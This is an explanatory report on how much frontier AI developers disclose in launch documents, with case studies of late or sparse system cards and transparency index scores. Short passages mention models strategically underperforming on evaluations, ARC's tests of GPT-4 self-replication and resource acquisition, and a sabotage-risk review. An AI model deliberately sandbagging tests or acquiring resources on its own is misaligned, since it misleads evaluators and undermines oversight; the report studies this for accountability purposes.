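# How much AI developers disclose at launch, and whether thinner system cards signal withheld capabilities

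## What launch documents are and what they can disclose

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a document describing what the model is for, how it scored on tests, what harm it could do and what the company has done about that harm. Outsiders have few other ways to learn how a developer tested a model before selling access to it. This matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their documents have been less detailed than earlier ones or have come late, and some models have had none. Some observers take this as a sign that the companies are withholding stronger capabilities. Judging that suspicion requires knowing what the documents normally contain and what the companies promised to put in them.

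### Model cards, system cards and technical reports

The first launch document was the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one to two pages to accompany any trained model. Commercial face recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and buyers got little warning from the paperwork that came with such systems. The card therefore breaks test results down by group, and lists the model's version, intended uses, unsuitable uses and evaluation data. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues asked for much less about training. They acknowledge in their template that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not expect companies to reveal proprietary techniques, so keeping training methods secret is consistent with the original idea of a model card.

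System cards were developed because separate model cards can't explain a product that combines several models. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype for the software that ranks Instagram posts, which uses several models and a good deal of ordinary code. The accompanying paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), proposed an overview of the components, how they interact and what data they use. OpenAI and Anthropic now use the same name for a different kind of document, published at launch, which reports safety testing, risk ratings and safeguards for a model as deployed. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

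A technical report is closer to a scientific paper and describes how a model was built and how it performs. In practice the labels overlap. Google DeepMind calls its launch documents model cards, and its index page, *Model cards*, describes them as "simple, structured overviews". OpenAI put the system card for GPT-4 inside the technical report. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 headings. No authoritative standard sets what a developer must include, so a document's label is a poor guide to its content. "Launch document" is the safer term for all of them, and it also covers the separate risk reports that some developers publish.

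Developers write these documents themselves. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a company has reason to show its system in a good light and may disclose selectively. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that, as of December 2025, developers took part in outside evaluations voluntarily and most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. But government institutes in Britain and the United States tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first reviews to reach even the lowest of their four levels of audit. More often, a system card mentions outside evaluators without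 naming them or omits their methods, so the reader cannot tell whether the developer softened a bad result or left it out.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A launch document can disclose the model's size, its training data and method, and the computing power used to train it. It can report capability results, such as scores on exams or programming tasks, and safety results, such as how often the model complies with harmful requests. It can also explain the methods behind those results, including elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers used to draw out the model's best performance.

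Capability and safety testing overlap in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers report these tests under safety, but they measure ability. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, another LessWrong review, calls the biology tests in one OpenAI card "mostly straight up capability benchmarks". The pages on these tests are therefore the most interesting part of the document for anyone looking for hidden capabilities.

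A developer can disclose a lot about a model's performance and risks while withholding how it was built. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the standard example. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. But the report includes a long table of exam scores, including 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile, and states how many worked examples the model saw before each benchmark question. OpenAI also disclosed that it had to drop one benchmark result because parts of the benchmark were in the training data. The attached system card covers risks from bias to weapons proliferation. The pattern has continued with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their card is 319 pages long, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists their parameter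 count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

The claim that "OpenAI disclosed less" is therefore too vague to be useful unless it specifies what kind of information was left out. Withholding training details protects a developer's methods from competitors, but capability results and the methods testers used to obtain them are much more directly relevant to judging what a model can do.

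### Omission, lateness and absence

In this report, a launch document is thin if it is missing or late, or if it omits results or methods a reader needs to check its claims. Even a 300-page card can be thin on the one point a reader cares about.

Some image and video generators have system cards that omit safety topics, and others have no public card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) describes a check of public documents for 14 widely used generators, looking for tests related to child safety and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's card for DALL-E 3 covers explicit content but neither of those subjects, and Google's cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 cover none of the three. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. The paper warns that missing documentation is not evidence of missing safeguards, since a company may have protections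 it has never written up. Likewise, missing documentation is not evidence that a model lacks a capability.

Developers can also fail by publishing a document late. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool, according to Nolan and Kahn's (2025) article on the missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Until a late document appears, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is coming at all. Even afterward, it can be hard to tell when it first appeared. Google DeepMind's index gives a single "published or updated" date for each card, so a card that Google revised in June looks the same as one it first published in June.

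Lateness is also the weakest of the three as a sign of concealment. If the late document turns out to be complete, the developer has hidden nothing in the end, and haste is the more natural explanation. An omission, by contrast, can last as long as the model is in use.

### What developers promised to publish

Readers notice these failures partly because the companies promised better. In July 2023 seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The sixth concerns publication. According to the text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include:

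- the safety evaluations that the company ran, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as the findings are "responsible to publicly disclose";
- any serious weaknesses that affect what the model is suitable for;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, where the company used it to judge fitness for release.

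Under the first commitment, the companies also agreed to publish their procedures for safety and for adversarial testing. The pledge therefore covers results and some methods, but not model size, training data or training compute.

The words "within scope" narrow the commitment considerably. In July the scope was models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose new model only matched the leader owed no report. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House adopted a much broader scope when eight more companies signed in September 2023, covering models more powerful than the signatory's own previous best. They also criticize the vague wording and note that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor compliance. The commitments survived the change of administration, although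 the new government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

The second pledge came out of the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced 16 signatories, among them xAI, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The pledge's official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more had joined by February 2025. In the copy held by the policy archive AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promise public transparency about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where this "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information"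 out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share details they cannot publish with trusted parties, including their home governments. The pledge covers any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones.

Neither pledge sets a deadline for a launch document. The White House text ties reports to public releases but does not require them on release day. The only date in the Seoul text applies to safety frameworks, the general policies on severe risks that each company was to publish by the AI summit in France in early 2025. A report published a month after launch goes against the spirit of both pledges, but it is harder to show that it violates the wording of either. Laws in some places have since added firmer duties.

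Two other gaps matter more for the question of withheld capabilities. The White House reporting promise covers only public releases, so a developer doesn't have to report on a model it keeps inside the company, however capable the model is. Both pledges also let a developer leave out sensitive findings in good faith, which gives signatories the best excuse to omit the results most likely to reveal an alarming capability.

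### Three forms of withheld capability

A withheld capability is an ability of a developer's model that the public cannot use or does not know about. It can take three forms, and launch documents bear on each differently.

The plainest form of withheld capability is an unreleased model. A developer may use a model internally before or without releasing it, which is known as internal deployment. It may also choose a restricted release, which gives only selected users access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies use internally deployed models for AI research, for generating training data and for testing other models. One of its examples is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company used widely in-house during the later stages of the model's development. A developer can still disclose what an unreleased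 model can do. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing it.

In the second form, the developer releases the model but blocks some of its abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents the two as configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Behold Mythos!* explains that in the earlier Fable 5, classifiers scan each prompt, and a flagged request is either refused or answered by a weaker model, with a notice to the user. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model, announcing in *Path to Astra* that a group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions first. Withholding of this kind is the developer's stated policy, and a full launch document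 would describe it.

In the third form, which is harder to see, the model is available but its reported results understate what it can do. Testers may have used poor prompts or too few attempts, or the model may have refused to answer. OpenAI acknowledged the problem of refusals in its card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, saying that because the models refuse some requests, "evaluation scores can underestimate their underlying capabilities if not adjusted". OpenAI therefore counts such refusals as successes. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 30 and gets 30 wrong. The raw score is 40% and the adjusted score is 70%. If the model would have got some of the refused questions wrong, its real ability lies between the two. The adjusted score may therefore overstate what the model can do, and the LessWrong review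 suggests that the adjustment produced the few large jumps in Astra's results.

This third form can occur without anyone at the company deciding to hide anything. Brundage and colleagues expect that more capable systems will be more likely to perform badly on tests for strategic reasons of their own, in which case the developer may be as unaware as everyone else. A document's methods section is also most directly relevant to this form. A reader who knows the prompts, the number of attempts and how refusals were treated can judge whether a score is too low, which is impossible from the score alone.

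### The claim

The claim to be tested is that a developer is more likely to be withholding capabilities when its launch documents become thinner. Because the claim is about probability, one thin document from a developer that is withholding nothing would not refute it, nor would one secret model prove it. For the claim to be true, documents must become thinner more often at developers that are withholding capabilities than at developers that are not.

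Developers may publish thin documents whether or not they are withholding a stronger model. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation takes dedicated staff, that companies in a hurry treat it as secondary to the product, and that detail can give away trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues, however, give reasons to expect public information to become less revealing as AI advances. One is that developers may keep dangerous systems in-house or offer them only to certain customers, which is the connection that suspicious observers have in mind. Another is that developers may publish less about a model so that criminals cannot use the details to break its safeguards. This second reason would make documents thinner as models grow more capable, but it could apply to a model that anybody can already use, in which case a thin document would be a sign that the model is capable and not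 that the developer is withholding anything stronger.

A fair test therefore has to count the suspicious cases, the thin documents with no hidden model behind them, and the withheld models about which the developer published a lot.

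## Launches where details were withheld, late or missing, 2023 to 2025

Critics of thin launch documents tend to cite the same few releases. In March 2023, OpenAI published a long report with GPT-4 but left out how it had built the model. Between February and July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI launched five more models or tools with documents that were late, sparse or absent. For two of those five, the developer later published the risk results that were missing at launch.

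### GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report (Willison, 2023). Only one paragraph of the report covers how OpenAI built the model. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 is a transformer, the usual type of neural network for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next word of a text, then adjusted it using human feedback on its answers. The company withheld further details, including the model's size and training method.

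OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding technical details about GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing concern, but that he expected this to change as models became more powerful. OpenAI also planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of publishing. Both reasons concern what others might do with the details, so they would apply equally to a company with no stronger model in reserve.

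The report contains much more about what GPT-4 could do, including some poor results. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. But it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode and ranked below the 5th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces. Some exam questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two results.

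OpenAI also described how it had predicted part of GPT-4's performance before training finished. It trained smaller models by the same method and recorded each one's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It then fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the results, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI added. None of the smaller models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

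Predicting the loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, so OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It based these predictions on small models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

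The charts of these results set GPT-4's training compute to 1, so they show how performance improves with compute but not how much compute OpenAI used. A developer that can forecast a large model's performance from small ones can tell roughly what its next model will do long before outsiders can. OpenAI could have kept this ability secret, but it published the method and the results.

The attached system card gives more information about withholding than the report does. In it, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 and that the company had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before launch. *GPT 4*, a web page of notes on the model, quotes the same sentence with "eight months" instead of six, so the wording may have differed between versions. Based on the dates, GPT-4 launched about six and a half to seven and a half months (195 to 225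 days) after training ended, depending on when in August that was.

For more than half a year, OpenAI had a model that considerably outperformed existing language models, and the public could not use it. This was clearly a withheld capability, and OpenAI disclosed it in its own launch document. A company that wanted to hide how far ahead it was would have had good reason to leave out the August date.

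OpenAI said it waited partly because it feared a race, in which competitors would hurry and lower their safety standards in response to GPT-4. It recruited forecasters with good track records to estimate what would reduce this risk. They predicted that delaying another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would both help. OpenAI doubted that staying quiet works well once people can use a new ability for themselves. Even so, wanting to avoid alarming rivals is another innocent reason a developer might say little about a model.

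The card is weaker on one dangerous capability, GPT-4's ability to copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested the model and found it ineffective at both. But OpenAI gave ARC only earlier versions, and ARC could not fine-tune them (train them further for the task). OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had a longer context window and solved problems better, both of which were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. It added that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final model. The result might have understated what GPT-4 could do at launch. Readers can see this weakness only because OpenAI described how ARC did the test.

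### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

OpenAI had at least published its risk tests on launch day. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing risk tests or a model card. It labelled the model "experimental" and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". TIME reported that within days Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

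On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to a later account in TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that Google releases experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback and publishes a card when it launches the production version. That policy is hard to accept for a model that Google had just offered to hundreds of millions of people, though it would be reasonable for a small trial.

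Google published the first card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) ends on a page numbered 7, though Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. It includes a full table of benchmark scores for the model and its rivals, but only five safety figures, each a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's policies in text answers fell by 3.6%. Google did not give the older model's rate, so readers could not work out how often either model violated the policies. Google also listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, but gave no results from them and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

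Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, and might still not have finished it. Alternatively, it might have adopted a policy of holding back results until it had released the model to all users. Neither explanation involves Google hiding a stronger model. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

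Dataconomy reported similar complaints from Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, including that Google had not mentioned the Frontier Safety Framework. A copy of the card dated 16 April does mention it in a list of tests. Either the critics missed the line or Google added it without changing the date. Either way, the card lists the framework without giving a result that readers could check.

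Google published the results on 28 April, 34 days after launch, when it updated the card with what TIME described as a 17-page document. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, explains how the tests work. Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research, and deception by the model itself. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level as an early warning.

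Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it reached the alert threshold for the first level of "cyber uplift", which concerns help to attackers. On Google's broadest set of hacking challenges, the March version of the model solved 21 of 48, including 4 of the 12 hard ones. Google concluded that models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future", and began testing more often and speeding up work on its safeguards. The first card had left out the alert threshold result, which was probably the later document's most important finding for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities.

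The evidence is mixed on whether Google knew about the warning when it released the model. In the April card, Google listed the framework's evaluations among tests it had held "prior to release". In the May version, it removed those words from the same passage and gave the framework's tests their own section. Google also wrote in May that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Under its framework, if one model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. Google could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro without breaking its own rules even if it had not finished the dangerous-capability tests.

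That makes Bankston's first explanation, unfinished testing, somewhat more plausible than a decision to withhold bad news. The card does not include the test dates, which would settle the question. In either case, the public could already use the model without knowing how good it was at hacking.

In the May card, Google also recalculated the safety figures it had published in April for the March model. The improvement in text safety rose from 3.6% to 7.0%, while the improvement for questions about images fell from 4.2% to 0.8%. Google explained that it had revised its evaluations and warned that the new figures were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

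Google took even longer to publish the full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which includes a chart with data from 16 June and so came out at least 83 days after the launch. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, dates it to late June. Google had announced in April that the report would follow the general release of the model family, so it was not late by the company's own schedule. The report also covers some of what OpenAI had refused to disclose about GPT-4. Google trained the models on its own TPUv5p chips, in groups of 8,960 spread over several data centers, and the chips spent 93.4% of the run on useful computation. Google apparently did not consider its training hardware too sensitive to discuss, though it had taken far longer to publish its risk results than its benchmark scores.

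On 29 August, the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including Des Browne, a former defense secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" the pledge it had made in Seoul. They asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests. The first two requests address a weakness in the pledge, which has no deadline for launch documents.

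The letter also concerned the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Reporters had been asking Google since April whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google had not answered. The updated card mentioned outside testers but did not name them. In August Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute, but only after releasing it on 25 March. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers.

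In its defense, Google said it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", as part of their development. The institute got access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, so the claim about checks is true of that model only if development includes the period after release. The Seoul pledge did not require Google to give the institute early access, but signatories did promise to explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing risks. Google's long silence about the institute's role is therefore easier to call a breach than the late access.

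### OpenAI's deep research tool and GPT-4.1, February to May 2025

Earlier that year, OpenAI had also released a product before publishing its system card. On 2 February 2025 it launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports, for Pro subscribers. The launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025), included benchmark scores. With web browsing, the tool correctly answered 26.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier model o1.

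OpenAI's announcement did not address risk until the next day, when the company added a note. The note said that OpenAI had tested the model thoroughly, rated its overall risk as medium, and would publish a system card when it extended access to the Plus plan. It did both on 25 February, 23 days after the launch (TIME reported 22).

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported that deep research was the first model the company had rated medium risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's scale had four levels (low, medium, high and critical), and its policy at the time allowed it to deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. Deep research therefore had the highest cybersecurity rating at which OpenAI could release it. The February note had given only the overall rating, so for three weeks outsiders could not know that a model had reached medium in cybersecurity for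 the first time.

OpenAI said it had used the time before the wider release for more human and automated testing of selected risks. Its policy was to publish the system card when the product reached a wider audience, not when sales began. The policy was coherent, and OpenAI stated it a day after the launch and followed it. But paying customers were already using the product, and until the card was published, they and everyone else had to trust that it was safe.

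Deep research also fits poorly with the idea that a missing card points to a hidden model. When OpenAI launched the tool, 73 days before releasing o3 on 16 April, it said openly that the tool ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI had already announced o3, so readers knew that a stronger general model was coming. In the card it published later, OpenAI described its dangerous-capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more than its testers had seen.

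OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025 without a system card. The company told reporters that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 as not a frontier model was accurate. Google's May card for Gemini includes GPT-4.1 and o3 in its comparison table, using the scores that OpenAI had reported. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and o3 scored 69.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% and o3 scored 83.3%. The pledges also did not clearly require a report for GPT-4.1, since they covered only models at or beyond the frontier.

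About seven weeks earlier, however, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5, dated 27 February (OpenAI, 2025), even though it had found no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. GPT-4.5 also trailed the reasoning models, scoring 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified against 49.3% for the smaller o3-mini, according to the table in Google's April card. By that precedent, trailing the reasoning models was not enough to excuse GPT-4.1's missing card. GPT-4.1 also beat GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified by more than 16 points, although it did worse on science and factual questions.

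Kahn and Nolan argued that without a report for GPT-4.1, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had crossed the risk level that would block a release. OpenAI's own tests had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, though below that level, and the company was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported a 21.4-point gain over GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified.

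OpenAI's safety report for o3 and o4-mini, published with those models that same week, partly answered this criticism. If the stronger o3 was safe enough to release, a weaker model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous either. But that reasoning works only for dangerous capabilities. How often a model complies with harmful requests, or gives in to a user who tries to trick it, depends on its training and can't be inferred from another model's results. The critics were right that they had no evidence on those questions.

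OpenAI filled that gap about a month later, in May 2025, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened its Safety Evaluations Hub. This web page listed its models' scores on harmful content, attempts to get around safeguards, factual errors and conflicting instructions. The hub made it easier to compare models and follow their scores after launch, but it did not include the dangerous-capability tests that a full system card would have reported.

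In the week it launched GPT-4.1, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which severe risks it tests for, and dropped persuasion, meaning a model's ability to manipulate people into harmful acts or false beliefs. OpenAI had rated deep research medium in that category two months earlier. Later system cards could therefore omit persuasion results because of a publicly announced policy change, regardless of what the models could do.

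### Llama 4 and Grok 4, April to August 2025

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025 with a model card but no technical report, although it had written a long one for Llama 3. Kahn and Nolan judged the card similar in length and detail to Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety experts criticized Meta's card for the same faults.

Unlike the other models, Llama 4 was released for download. Outsiders could run any test on it and even train it further, so a sparse card could not hide the released model's abilities for long. It was harder to find out what Meta had tested before release. That matters more for a downloadable model than for one behind a company's website, because the developer can't take it back if there is a problem.

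Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. On 29 August, TIME reported that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for the model, which would be a gap of at least 29 days. This is weaker evidence than a dated document, because xAI could have posted a report without announcing it. TIME did not report any explanation from xAI, whereas Google and OpenAI gave reasons that can be assessed. xAI had signed the Seoul pledge, and it would be hard to argue that the pledge didn't cover a model its owner presented as a leading one.

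### How far the cases go

These cases show that developers released models without the information that readers had been led to expect. The documents show the dates and, in most cases, the company's explanation. In 2025, Google called its model experimental, while OpenAI called the deep research launch limited and GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". All three explanations concern whether a report was due yet, or at all. The pledges would have allowed both companies to argue that the findings were too dangerous to publish, but neither gave that reason for a late or missing report.

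Developers also published capability results much sooner than risk results. Google and OpenAI advertised benchmark scores when they launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research and GPT-4.1, which a company that wanted people to underestimate its models would be unlikely to do. Dangerous capabilities, especially hacking, were the exception. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and deep research turned out to have triggered a new warning or reached a new rating for hacking. Two cases are too few to show that worrying results delay a system card, but they are a good reason to read the dangerous-capability results first when a late document appears.

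These cases can't show that disclosure was getting worse. Reporters seldom write about cards that arrive on time, so a list drawn from news coverage will be mostly failures. OpenAI published full cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 in the same months, and TIME contrasted the late deep research card with GPT-5, whose report came out on launch day. Google also seems to have improved. Google DeepMind's index dates the latest version of the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the model's launch day, so the card cannot have been late. Finding a trend would require counting all launches, including those without disclosure problems.

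Outsiders also can't infer a hidden motive from a late report, because a company stalling over an alarming result and one that is merely slow with its paperwork can both release a model, promise a report and publish it weeks later. The limited evidence about stronger models goes against the suspicion that thinner cards signal withheld capabilities. In the same week, OpenAI documented o3 but not GPT-4.1, which was weaker. It also launched deep research without a card, but said that the product was based on the upcoming o3. When it launched GPT-4 with a very detailed card, it disclosed the long wait before the model's release.

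The table sets out the dates. It counts delays from the day the first users outside the company got access.

| Model or tool | Launch | Document | Document date | Delay in days | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Technical report with system card | 14 March 2023 | 0 | Model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | System card | 25 February 2025 | 23 | Detailed risk results, until the card appeared |
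| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | First model card | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Dangerous-capability results |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Updated model card | 28 April 2025 | 34 | Names of outside testers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Technical report | 16 June 2025 or later | At least 83 | Nothing further that Google had promised for this date |
| Llama 4 | Early April 2025 | Model card | By 9 April 2025 | A few at most | Technical report, detailed safety results |
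| GPT-4.1 | Mid-April 2025 | No card; scores on the Safety Evaluations Hub | May 2025 | About 30, for the scores | Dangerous-capability results |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August 2025, according to TIME | Not applicable | At least 29 | Any safety report |

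## Transparency scores and counts of reported evaluations

The best-known measure of disclosure across many companies and several years is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. About two-thirds of that fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored, although people often cite the fall as proof that AI companies have become more secretive.

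### How the index works

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies that build these models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each "yes". Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the rules are and how it affects society.

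Each indicator has a written standard, and a company earns either a full point or none, so a vague answer scores the same as no answer. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), shows how this worked for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI earned a point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. It earned none for stating that o3 learned from public, partner and user data, because the scorers thought this left the actual methods unclear. To earn the point for training data size, a company must give at least a rounded figure, such as 4 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Google named the type of chip and the size of each group of chips in its Gemini 2.5 technical report, but it got no point for hardware because that indicator requires the number of chips.

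The researchers have changed how they collect information. In 2023 they searched public sources themselves and scored ten companies. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports answering every indicator, which let the companies publish facts they had never disclosed. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers wrote reports for six more that they considered important, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

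For those six companies, an AI agent searched the same kinds of sources in parallel. On average, it found more than the human searchers did on 13 indicators per company and less on 8. So even expert searchers miss a good deal, and a score of zero can mean that nobody found the right document.

Two researchers then scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company had a week to send its first response to its scores, and some followed up with long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. A company that contests its scores can therefore gain more points than most companies lost between 2024 and 2025.

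### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The table gives the scores of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. AI21 Labs' 2024 score is a range because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports only that the company's score fell by less than 10 points.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
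|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |

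Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell, leaving out AI21 Labs. Those six lost 93 points in total, with Meta and Mistral accounting for 66. IBM and Writer together gained 47. Across all nine companies, the average fall was between 5 and 6 points, about a third of the headline figure.

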